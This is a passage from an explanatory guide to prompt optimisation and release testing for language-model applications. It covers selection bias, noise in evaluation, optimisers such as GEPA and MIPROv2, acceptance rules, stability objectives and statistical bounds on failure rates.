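| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 33 | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 3.0 points |
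| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 points | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

On CivilComments, chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the observed one about three times in four. On MultiNLI, the improvement is well above the chance baseline, and 15 of the 33 prompts also significantly improved accuracy on the whole test.

Multiplying a typical standard error by the expected lead of the best of N prompts gives rough baselines of 2.7, 2.1 and 2.9 points. The resampled baselines are clearly lower for the second and third tasks, because the prompts share much of their sampling error. The two methods agree on CivilComments, where the worst group often changes between resamples, so different prompts are scored on different groups and share less of their error.

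Picking the best-scoring prompt exaggerates gains, but tracking only the worst group's score can conceal a real improvement, as it did in the six-language task. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. The model caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, up from 60%, though it also raised more false alarms. But accuracy on German fell by about 3 points, possibly by chance, and German became the worst language. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

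A gain can also be real but specific to one model. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* reports four significant gains with Gemma 3 12B on the group that initially scored worst, but none held up on either of two other models. Two of the four prompts did significantly worse than the starting prompt on at least one of those models. If the gains were due to lucky selection, they would shrink towards zero on retesting, not become significant losses, so the prompts probably addressed mistakes particular to Gemma.

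### When more test questions weaken the signal

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where searching with two questions worked better than searching with thirty, although the sample-size arithmetic suggests using as many as possible. The researchers trained one model to write system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) and rewarded it for the accuracy that another, unchanged model achieved with each prompt.

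The measured accuracies of different prompts vary for two reasons:

variance of measured accuracy ≈ variance between prompts + variance between responses

The first part is the true difference between prompts on the training questions. The second is sampling noise, whose variance is the average of p(1 − p)/(K·M), where p is the chance of a correct answer, K the number of questions and M the number of responses to each. With 30 questions, one response each and p = 0.5 for every question, the noise has a standard deviation of 9 points, which is too large for a search to reliably detect a 2-point difference between prompts.

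Gao and colleagues measured how much scores varied between prompts and how much they varied from sampling noise, using 16 prompts and 128 responses per question for each prompt. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about format and content, the difference between prompts was much larger than the noise, but on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the noise was larger. Prompt optimisation improved accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on all 30 AIME problems from 2024 barely changed accuracy on the 2025 problems.

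Adding questions reduced the noise but also the variance between prompts, because different prompts did better on different questions. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 50% of the time with prompt A, and the reverse with prompt B. The prompts are 40 points apart on either problem alone, but their average scores across both problems are equal.

The researchers therefore looked for small groups of questions on which the prompts differed most and trained only on those, sampling more responses to each question. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

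| Benchmark | Training questions | Gain on those questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | None (original model) | – | 47.0% |
| | All 30 | 0 points | 47.2% |
| | Best pair | 21 points | 54.0% |
| | Another pair | 9 points | 50.1% |
| | One question | 7 points | 47.8% |
| | A different single question | 7 points | 45.0% |
| IFBench | None (original model) | – | 35.0% |
| | All 64 | 15 points | 39.5% |
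| | 16 | 18 points | 37.4% |
| | 4 | 25 points | 35.7% |
| | 1 | 38 points | 35.4% |

The result for the best AIME pair is unlikely to be luck, because the same prompt improved accuracy on the 2026 problems by 8 points, helped on two other competitions and worked on a larger model from the same family. But the method is less reliable than this result suggests. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best pair added only 1.4 points on the 2025 problems. Using the successful pair as GEPA's training or validation set produced no gain. Finding the pair also took a lot of computation, with 128 responses for each combination of 16 prompts and 30 questions, or 61,440 responses in total.

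### Why larger selection sets still help

Gao and colleagues' "variance between prompts" mixes two things that matter differently to a user. Some prompts are better on most questions, and the variance from this, s², remains however many questions the test contains. Others merely suit particular questions. If those preferences are independent, with variance τ² per question, the total over K questions is

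variance between prompts = s² + τ²/K

A search can use both parts to raise its training score, but only the first improves answers to new questions. The second is the same as the data noise in Hu and Tang's comparisons. Adding varied questions therefore removes apparent differences that would have misled the search. On IFBench, training on a single question raised the score by 38 points on that question but by less than half a point on new ones.

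The formula also casts doubt on part of the p1 explanation. With M fixed, sampling noise and τ²/K both fall in proportion to 1/K. If the same prompts were best on every IFBench question, the signal-to-noise ratio would rise with more questions. In p1 the ratio stayed constant, which the paper takes as a sign that IFBench questions favour the same prompts. A constant ratio fits independent preferences better, at least among the 16 initial prompts. On AIME the ratio fell, which suggests that some problems favoured opposite prompts.

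The two AIME problems seem to have worked because they made better prompts stand out. With one response to each of 30 problems, no prompt stood out and training stayed close to its starting point. With 16 responses to each of two well-chosen problems, the search made progress and found a prompt telling the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends. That advice happened to work on other problems too, but many other small sets led to prompts that didn't.

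A small set can therefore help find a promising prompt, but it can't show that the prompt is better. At v = 0.10, a comparison on two questions has a standard error of 22 points. The evidence that the AIME prompt worked came from later competitions, whose problems were not used in the search.

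## Running a prompt search that gives trustworthy gains

A search can find a better prompt even if its own scores exaggerate the improvement. To get both a good prompt and a believable estimate of the gain, a team can work through these steps in order:

1. Fix the scoring, including the model settings, the maximum output length and the program that reads the answers.
2. Score the starting prompt twice to measure the noise.
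3. Split the data into questions whose failures the optimiser may read, a selection set and a held-out set.
4. Choose a search method.
5. Write down the rule for accepting a change and the rule for stopping.
6. Run the search, then score the starting prompt and the winner once on the held-out set.

### Scoring, noise and data

The output length limit belongs in the first step because it can change which prompt wins. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tuned prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. They compared GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, an optimiser based on written criticism. MIPROv2's prompts scored lowest of the three (40.6%) when answers were limited to 200 tokens, but the same prompts scored highest (63.9%) with a limit of 1,024. These prompts made the model reason at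 length before answering, and the shorter limit cut off many of the answers.

Scoring the starting prompt twice shows how many answers change when the wording doesn't. It doesn't show the error that comes from the choice of questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, estimate that second error before the search begins. Their optimiser, BudgetAPO, scores the starting prompt on 16 questions, calculates the standard deviation σ of the scores, and sets the number of selection questions to

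n = (σ/τ)²

where τ is the standard error they are willing to accept, normally 10 points. A σ of 0.48 gives 23 questions. A σ of 0.23 gives 5, which the program raises to its minimum of 10. Extra questions leave less of the budget for searching. With 250 calls to the model and two candidates per round, 10 questions allow 11 rounds and 25 questions allow only 4. An error of 10 points is small enough to weed out terrible prompts but far too large to confirm a gain of 2 points.

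The three-way split stops the optimiser from writing the answers to selection questions into the prompt. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) lets its optimiser read individual training cases but shows it only average scores for the other sets. An average score can still guide the search, so it is safer to hide the held-out score until the search is over. A team with very few labelled examples may have to use the same questions for feedback and selection. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) did this and found no systematic overfitting on public benchmarks, but checking for overfitting still required separate test questions.

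### How optimisers propose and choose prompts

| Type of search | Source of new prompts | Cause of stalling it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Generate and select | Fresh prompts based on a few random examples | A rugged landscape |
| Single-line hill climbing | Edits to the current best prompt | None in particular, but it is cheap and works well on smooth landscapes |
| Population (GEPA) | Edits to any of several good prompts | Local optima |
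| Joint search (MIPROv2) | Combinations of instructions and solved examples | Interactions between instructions and examples |
| Agent that reads failures | Edits based on an analysis of many errors | Edits that don't suit the task |

None of these methods creates headroom where there is none, and all of them can overfit.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes the steps of its loop:

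1. For each validation question, GEPA notes which prompts in the pool do best. It then picks a prompt to edit at random, favouring those that lead or tie on many questions.
2. It runs that prompt on a small batch of training questions. A language model reads the results and revises the prompt.
3. The revised prompt answers the same batch. If it passes this check, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
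4. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Suppose prompt A scores 80% and prompt B scores 70%, but B answers some questions that A always gets wrong. Ordinary hill climbing would discard B, but GEPA sometimes edits it. The original paper, *GEPA* (2025), explains that always editing the highest-scoring prompt often traps the search in a local optimum. A weakness of GEPA's approach is that a prompt may lead on a single question by luck.

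MIPROv2 searches for instructions and examples together. As *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes it, the program collects solved examples from successful runs, has a language model write candidate instructions, and looks for the best combination by Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict which untested combinations are likely to score well. Because MIPROv2 tests instructions and examples in combination, it can find an instruction that works well only alongside certain examples, which a search that changes one thing at a time might miss.

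ReAPO, an agent built by Dumitrescu and colleagues at the software company UiPath, examines up to 15 of the worst answers in each round, groups the errors by cause and revises the prompt. To test how much this analysis helps, the researchers gave the agent only the overall score. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the edits, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68.5% to 39.3%, about the same as with no optimisation. When GPT-5 wrote them, it fell only from 68.2% to 66.8%. But on a less familiar task, scheduling meetings, GPT-5 reached 71.1% with the analysis and 36.1% without it, which was worse than the starting prompt's 51.4%. A strong model may already have learned what helps on a public benchmark, so a company's own task is a better test of whether its optimiser needs detailed feedback.

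ReAPO also shows the risk of revising a single line of prompts. On an insurance task, an early edit told the model to answer in plain text instead of submitting its answer through the required tool, so the affected answers received no score. Every later version inherited the mistake. ReAPO still raised accuracy from 57.3% to 80.2%, but GEPA reached 90.3%.

Sometimes a search stalls because of the feedback it receives. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) used GEPA to write prompts for removing personal details from text. On one task, the search levelled off at a score of about 0.62 with simple numerical feedback, and at a similar score with detailed feedback. It scored higher when it started with simple feedback and then switched to detailed feedback.

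### No optimiser wins everywhere

No method is consistently best in the 2026 comparisons. *PrefPO* (2026) reports average scores of 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA over nine tasks. Zhu and colleagues compared random rewriting, a genetic algorithm and a team of agents, and each came first on one of three tasks. The margins were at most 2 points on test sets of 168 to 441 items, so the order could easily be due to chance.

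The number of calls an optimiser is allowed also affects its results. Liu and colleagues gave six optimisers 250 calls each. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, because its first validation pass can use several hundred calls. BudgetAPO had the highest average on each of the five models tested, but the second-best method varied by model.

Most of these teams were testing their own method against rivals, and their starting points differed. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on HotpotQA by 30 points, from 37% to 68%. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it added less than 3 points to the same model on the same dataset, where the unoptimised score was already 63%. A large published gain may therefore be due mainly to a poor starting prompt or program.

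Optimisation can also lower the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, and 49% of the 72 runs ended below the unoptimised score. Yet all six methods helped on one of the tasks, by up to 6.8 points, so the task seems to have mattered more than the method.

It makes sense to try the simplest search first. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a method that repeatedly shows a language model a few random examples, asks it for a prompt, and keeps the prompt that scores best. With GPT-4.1 mini, this method matched GEPA's average accuracy over six benchmarks, using an average of 1,761 evaluations per task compared with GEPA's 3,936. Results varied by task, with GEPA 6 points better on HotpotQA and the simple method better at following precise instructions. These figures come from single runs, but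 a team can run both methods with the same budget to see whether the more elaborate one adds anything on its own task.

### When to accept a change

Suppose an edit corrects 9 of 100 answers and spoils 3, a measured gain of 6 points. Different acceptance rules treat it differently.

| Rule | How it works | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Accept any gain above zero | Accept |
| Paired test (McNemar) | Ask how often chance alone would make at least 9 of the 12 changes corrections. The answer is 7.3% | Reject at the 5% level |
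| PACE | Start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1.5 for each correction and by 0.5 for each spoiled answer, and accept if it ever reaches 20 | Accept only if the first eight changes are all corrections |
| Select then confirm | Choose the best candidate on half of the questions, then check that it also wins on the other half | Depends on how the changes are divided |
| Bayesian threshold | Combine the measured gain with what earlier edits usually achieved | Accept, if the typical edit is only slightly harmful |

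For the Bayesian rule, let μ be the average true effect of an edit, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard error of the measurement. If the candidates' errors are independent, the rule accepts an edit when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². In the example, e is 3.4 points. If edits on average lose 1 point and s is 2 points, the threshold is 2.9 points. The edit passes with its measured gain of 6 points, but the best estimate of its true gain is 0.8 points.

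None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 selection items, the Bayesian rule finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy on held-out questions and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, though either difference could be chance. The paired test did much worse on the TREC question-sorting task, finishing 7.4 points below greedy with one model and 12.3 below with another. On 16 items, even a prompt that spoils no answers must correct at least five to pass this test, a measured gain of 31 points, so the test rejects many real improvements.

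ZayxShawn, who developed PACE, got better results in a test that suited it, because the starting prompt contained one deliberately harmful instruction. Removing that instruction brought a very large gain, and most other edits were noise. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no gain on fresh questions, while PACE accepted only the real improvement. But with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same accuracy, and an ordinary paired test did as well as PACE. PACE's guarantee applies only to one candidate at a time on fresh questions. Hu and Tang point out that it no longer holds after choosing the best of several candidates or reusing the questions.

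Greedy acceptance is therefore a reasonable default for finding prompts. A stricter rule is worth considering when each accepted change creates extra work, such as review by a lawyer.

A search can stop after a fixed budget or after a set number of rounds without an accepted change. Kassianik and colleagues stopped after 50 variants or 10 rounds, whichever came first. A short search is often enough. Hu and Tang found that when Qwen3.5-4B improved a one-sentence instruction, the first round produced 90 to 112% of the final gain (a figure above 100% means that later rounds made the prompt worse). The search should not use the held-out score to decide when to stop, because that would make it another selection score.

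### Scoring the winner once

Even with these rules, the search's own score isn't trustworthy, because the search picked the prompt that scored best on those questions. Hu and Tang tested a small independent check that scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items the loop had never used for selection. In loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used. But an error of about 6 points is as large as a typical gain, and a measured improvement of 4 points could easily be a loss, so a final test needs far more than 64 items.

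Testing on separate questions can show whether a gain from a prompt search is real. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 maths test problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a second optimiser's apparent gain shrank to 0.4 points.

Testing on real users doesn't remove the bias either if you use the same results to choose the winner and measure its gain. Zhu and colleagues ran eight rounds of live experiments on Ash, a mental-health chatbot, each time keeping the version with the most users returning the next day. The measured gains compounded to a 29.4% improvement, but correcting for selection reduced this to 13.2%.

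The held-out comparison should also list which answers changed. In five of the nine configurations that Mitra and Mahmud (2026) examined in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. In one case, 17 outcomes changed, but the net change was only one item. If the new errors are more serious than the old ones, a prompt with a higher score may be worse for users.

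### Making stability part of the goal

A prompt that scores well may still depend heavily on its exact wording. A clinical study from January 2026 tried to prevent this by including the flip rate in the score. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, used the objective

J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The flip rate was measured using three paraphrases of each prompt, written by a language model. In each round, another model was given the wrong answers and the unstable ones, and proposed new prompts. The three tasks were deciding whether a patient's record supports a clinician's instruction, deciding whether a model's response is correct, and finding the recorded type of multiple sclerosis. The table compares searches for accuracy alone with searches for both accuracy and a low flip rate.

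| Task | Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction supported? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% |
| Response correct? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% |
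| Type of multiple sclerosis | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine cases, with an average drop of 7.4 points across all nine. Accuracy fell in seven, by an average of 3.7 points. Each figure averages three runs on the 50 examples that guided the search, so small differences mean little and the improvements in stability are probably overstated.

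The second row shows the danger of rewarding a low flip rate. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" to everything would have a flip rate of zero, and might score close to the row's 52.7% accuracy on yes-or-no questions. One safeguard is to set a minimum accuracy and choose the most stable prompt above it. Another is to maximise the average accuracy over several paraphrases, which gives no credit for a consistently wrong answer. With three paraphrases plus the original, this takes four times as many evaluations.

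### Requirements that the score leaves out

Most prompts also contain requirements that the score ignores, and an optimiser may damage them. Han and Kim tested this in 54 runs, with hypotheses registered in advance. For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt told the model to output only a JSON object, keep the answer within 20 words, and write "UNANSWERABLE" when the text did not contain the answer. On HotpotQA the model also had to cite its sources. In half of the runs the optimisers saw only the main score, and in the other half any answer that broke a requirement scored zero.

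The main score did not rise on the test set in 17 of the 54 runs. Thirteen of these were on IFEval, an instruction-following test where the starting prompt already scored 90.8%. The noise floor for new violations was the difference between two evaluations of the starting prompt, at most 0.7% of answers. Among the runs that optimised only the main score, new violations exceeded this floor in all 36 comparisons on HotpotQA, but in only 4 of 27 on SQuAD 2.0, the other question-answering task, and 6 of 81 on IFEval.

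Almost all of the apparent harm on HotpotQA came from the 200-token limit. The optimised prompts made the model reason before writing the JSON object, and 14 to 47% of responses hit the limit before the object appeared. Han and Kim counted each of these as breaking every requirement about content. With the 1,024-token limit, all responses were readable, and the model cited sources, admitted ignorance and kept to the word limit about as well as before. However, it still wrote reasoning before the object in 26 to 62% of responses, compared with 3% under the starting prompt, and any program that expects only JSON would fail on those responses.

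Two simple safeguards worked poorly. A filter that rejected any prompt with a net increase in violations selected the starting prompt in all nine HotpotQA runs, so the whole gain was lost. In three of those runs, the starting prompt failed the filter when scored again because one or two answers had changed. Giving zero for a violation during the search produced better-formatted answers with GEPA and TextGrad, but accuracy was 6 and 14 points lower, respectively. A more workable check would allow for the measured noise, count cut-off answers separately and set the strictest limits on the most important requirements. Zhu and colleagues, for example, excluded any version of their chatbot that did worse on tests of safety or flattery before comparing how many users returned.

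### When wording has little left to offer

Further searching is probably not worthwhile when very different prompts all score about the same, a larger budget brings no gain, or the remaining errors come from missing information. In one of Dumitrescu and colleagues' tests, on routing customer-support requests, neither ReAPO nor GEPA found a better prompt than the starting one, which scored 75.5%.

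Adding solved examples is the alternative that takes the fewest resources, but it may not help. On Zhu and colleagues' three tasks, examples alone changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.6 points.

Changing the steps around the model can help much more than rewording the prompt, because splitting a task into steps or adding a tool can remove errors that no instruction would. FAPO tries prompt edits first and changes the program only when they seem insufficient. On HoVer, which requires checking a claim against several Wikipedia articles, it found that the program was not retrieving enough evidence and added more searches. With GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy was 26% initially, 32% after GEPA and 80% after FAPO. On IFBench, FAPO added ordinary code to enforce some of the exact instructions, and the score rose to 86%, against 48% for GEPA. GEPA could change only the wording, so the comparison is uneven, but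 it indicates how much changing the program can add.

Changing the model can also raise scores more than improving the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests on seven benchmarks, Gemma-4-31B averaged 65.6% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", while Ministral-8B averaged 52.0% with prompts from the best optimiser.

Fine-tuning is the most expensive option, and it can change which prompt works best. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compared ways of combining prompt search with training on a hard version of HoVer. Optimising the prompt once and then training the model scored 18.7%, a much larger prompt-search budget scored 18.5%, and alternating between prompt search and training scored 22.9%. In a related test, replacing the trained model's own prompt with one optimised for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore search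 for a prompt again afterwards.

### A search from start to finish

An insurance company uses a language model to send each customer email to one of twelve departments. The prompt also tells the model to mark an email as urgent if it mentions an injury, but the score counts only whether the model chose the right department. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The team splits its 1,000 labelled emails into 200 for the optimiser to read, 300 for selection and 500 for a held-out set. The starting prompt gets 234 of the 300 selection emails right on the first run and 236 on the second, with six emails switching between right and wrong.

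Before the search, the team decides to ship a new prompt only if its held-out gain is at least 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for that gain excludes zero, and the prompt misses no more than two extra urgent emails. The team will start with eight prompts written from scratch, make four edits per round with greedy acceptance, and stop after two consecutive rounds without an improvement.

| Stage | Best new score on the selection set | Decision |
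|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 234 of 300 (78.0%) | – |
| Eight fresh prompts | 243 (81.0%) | Accept |
| Round 1 | 247 (82.3%) | Accept |
| Round 2 | 245 (81.7%) | Reject |
| Round 3 | 249 (83.0%) | Accept |
| Round 4 | 248 (82.7%) | Reject |
| Round 5 | 246 (82.0%) | Reject and stop |

The search reports a gain of 5 points. The team then scores both prompts once on the held-out emails.

| Held-out result | Starting prompt | Winner |
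|---|---|---|
| Correct department | 392 of 500 (78.4%) | 399 of 500 (79.8%) |
| Right where the other prompt is wrong | 24 | 31 |
| Injury emails marked urgent | 57 of 60 | 49 of 60 |

The held-out gain is 1.4 points, so the overstatement is 3.6 points. The two prompts differ on 55 emails, or 11%, which gives a standard error of √(0.11/500), about 1.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to +4.3 points. The winner may really be 3 points better at choosing departments, and reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points would take about 2,100 emails. But the winner also misses eight more emails about injuries, and the limit is two, so more data on departments wouldn't make it acceptable.

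The team keeps the starting prompt. It could put a stronger instruction about injuries back into the winning prompt, but that would make a new prompt, chosen after seeing the held-out results, so it would need a final test on fresh emails. The team reads the errors among the 200 emails it set aside for the optimiser. More than half involve two departments that handle the same kind of claim under different policies, and customers rarely say which policy they have. The team's next step is to let the model look up the customer's policy.

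## Testing an application when prompts and models change

A held-out score measures how well one prompt works with one model on inputs like those in the held-out set. After release, the model may change, developers may edit the text around the prompt, and users may start asking for different things. The team therefore needs a test it can rerun after any change and a way to investigate failures that users report.

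### Why one passing test covers so little

Suppose a ticket shop gives a discount to customers aged 65 or over. Testing the ages 30, 64, 65 and 80 covers almost every customer, because the program makes a single comparison and a programmer can see from the code that it treats 70 and 80 alike. Software testers call this equivalence partitioning. They divide the possible inputs into classes and test one case from each, plus extra cases at the edges.

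*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that testers of language models have no comparable method for natural-language inputs. A tester can put all emails about burst pipes into one class, but no line of code makes the model treat them alike. Ordinary programs can also fail on one odd input, but a programmer can usually find the faulty line and work out which other inputs it affects.

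Repeating a test helps only with variation between runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that a model that succeeds at a task 75% of the time passes three runs in a row only 42% of the time. Repeats can therefore expose an unreliable case, but even a hundred passes with one prompt are evidence about that prompt only. If inference is deterministic, runs after the first add no information.

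### A release test based on rates

A release test needs several kinds of input. The numbers below are invented for the example of the insurance company that uses a model to sort its emails.

| Inputs | Runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 fixed emails, covering common requests and past failures | 5 each | At least 95% of runs pass in each category |
| 4 variants of each fixed email | 2 each | Pass rate at most 3 points below that of the fixed emails |
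| 300 recent emails, chosen at random | 1 each | No serious failures |

A program or a judge checks whether each output meets the requirements, such as naming one of the twelve departments and marking injuries as urgent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise looks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and doesn't require identical text.

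The fixed emails let the team compare versions. But if developers keep changing the prompt until those emails pass, the emails become a selection set. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. It also proposes counting the requests for which two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or refusing. This is a flip rate between versions, and the team can read the outputs that flipped first. It does not count cases where both versions answer but one answer is wrong.

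Published pass thresholds vary. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) runs each case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds. It requires all safety cases and about 95% of ordinary cases to pass. The team never removes a regression case, so an old failure can't return unnoticed. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires 80% for task success and 95% for safety. It describes the safety threshold as near-zero tolerance, although 95% allows one failure in twenty.

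Requiring every run to pass can let an unreliable case through, yet block a release when a large set of cases is mostly reliable. A case that fails 5% of the time passes three runs in a row 86% of the time. But if each of 50 cases fails only 1% of the time and is run three times, all 150 runs pass in just 22% of tests. The team may then block a release because of bad luck, run the test again and release the same version.

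*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that fit both a good version and a bad one. More runs can settle the question, but they may be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, testing an agent once on 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

A sequential test requires fewer runs because the tester decides after each one whether to continue. Suppose a good version passes 95% of runs and a bad one 85%. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 for each pass and by 0.15/0.05 for each failure. The tester rejects the version if the score rises to 18 or above, and accepts it if the score falls to 0.105 or below. These limits keep the chance of rejecting the good version to about 5% and of accepting the bad one to about 10%. Three failures in a row are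 enough to reject a version and 21 passes in a row to accept it, while mixed results take longer. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

### Setting a limit of 1%

Suppose the insurance company wants to show that serious failures affect fewer than 1% of emails. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance that 300 randomly chosen emails would all pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if the team finds no failures in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

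In general, the bound p after n trials without a failure solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula for side effects in small medical trials and solves it as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. With 300 trials, the exact bound is 0.99%.

A limit of zero failures also rejects many acceptable versions. Allowing one or two failures requires more trials but treats good versions more fairly.

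| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The trials have to be independent. Running 30 emails ten times each gives 300 results but only 30 different inputs. On a repeatable server, ten runs of an email count as one, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. On other servers the bound lies between these two figures, depending on how much the runs of one email vary.

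The bound also covers only failures that the check can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is safe, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms. If the insurance company's check detects only half of the serious failures, zero detected failures in 300 trials gives a bound of about 2%.

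Finally, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. If all 300 emails came from a quiet month, it may not hold in the week after a storm, when customers write in a hurry and attach photographs. The fixed emails don't support such a bound, because the team chose them for their importance or difficulty. According to ExecutiveGov, a 2026 publication by the US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

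A prompt tuned on one task may not improve results even on a closely related one. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They then tested the prompts in short games for three models whose puzzle scores had improved significantly, and found no significant improvement in average move quality.

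### Changes that call for a retest

An application can change even if nobody edits its instructions.

| Change | What is different for the model | Useful extra test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The weights, and so potentially every logit | The whole release test |
| New template or tool description | The text around the user's request | Cases that use the tool, and similar cases that shouldn't |
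| Retrieved documents in another order | The position of the relevant passage | The same documents in several orders |
| Longer conversation | More earlier text, or a summary that replaces it | The same request after 0, 10 and 50 messages |
| New default settings | How the model picks tokens, or how long it reasons | Hard cases and long outputs |

The order of documents matters because models may overlook a passage in the middle of a long input. In a 2023 experiment cited by ICLR Blogposts, models found the right document more easily when it was near the beginning or end of a list. Those models are old, so a team should check whether its current model has the same weakness.

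Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding assistant in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort to make answers faster. A bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Finally, developers added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Users complained, but at first the company did not reproduce the problems in its own use or tests.

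The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage when it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. It used a broader set of tests for this, and one of them showed a 3% drop on two models. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt. Even several weeks of release testing can miss a regression that affects only some tasks.

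It is also better to change the model and the prompt one at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes changing both together as the riskiest kind of update. A team that needs to change both can test the new model first with the old prompt, then with the new one. If only the second test fails, the new prompt is the likely cause.

### Updates nobody announced

Providers can also change a service without telling customers. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI documents GPT-5 as a system that routes each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The product name therefore may not identify the model that answered.

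Chishti and colleagues tested 25 programming prompts on several Claude models. With Sonnet 4, one database function passed every test on the first day but failed a test for safe encoding the next day. They suggest that an unannounced change to the provider's systems caused the failure, but it could also have been chance. They ran each prompt only three to five times, and a function that fails one time in five would pass four runs in a row 41% of the time. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

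Stronger evidence comes from faults that Anthropic confirmed in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different context length, and InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted output from three models, and a third affected Haiku 3.5 requests for almost two weeks.

If each request had been routed independently, 20 test requests in that worst hour would have had a 97% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. A tester who sent all 20 in one session could have missed the fault, while some users encountered it repeatedly. Scheduled tests should therefore use separate sessions and run at different times of day. They can be much smaller than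 a release test, as long as the team runs the full test when a result looks unusual.

### Do tuned prompts carry over to a new model?

Studies of this question seem to disagree, mainly because they make different comparisons. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a prompt tuned for another model with the best prompt they could find for the new one. The figures below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

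| Prompt tuned for | Model used | Accuracy | Accuracy with that model's own best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7% | 79.5% |
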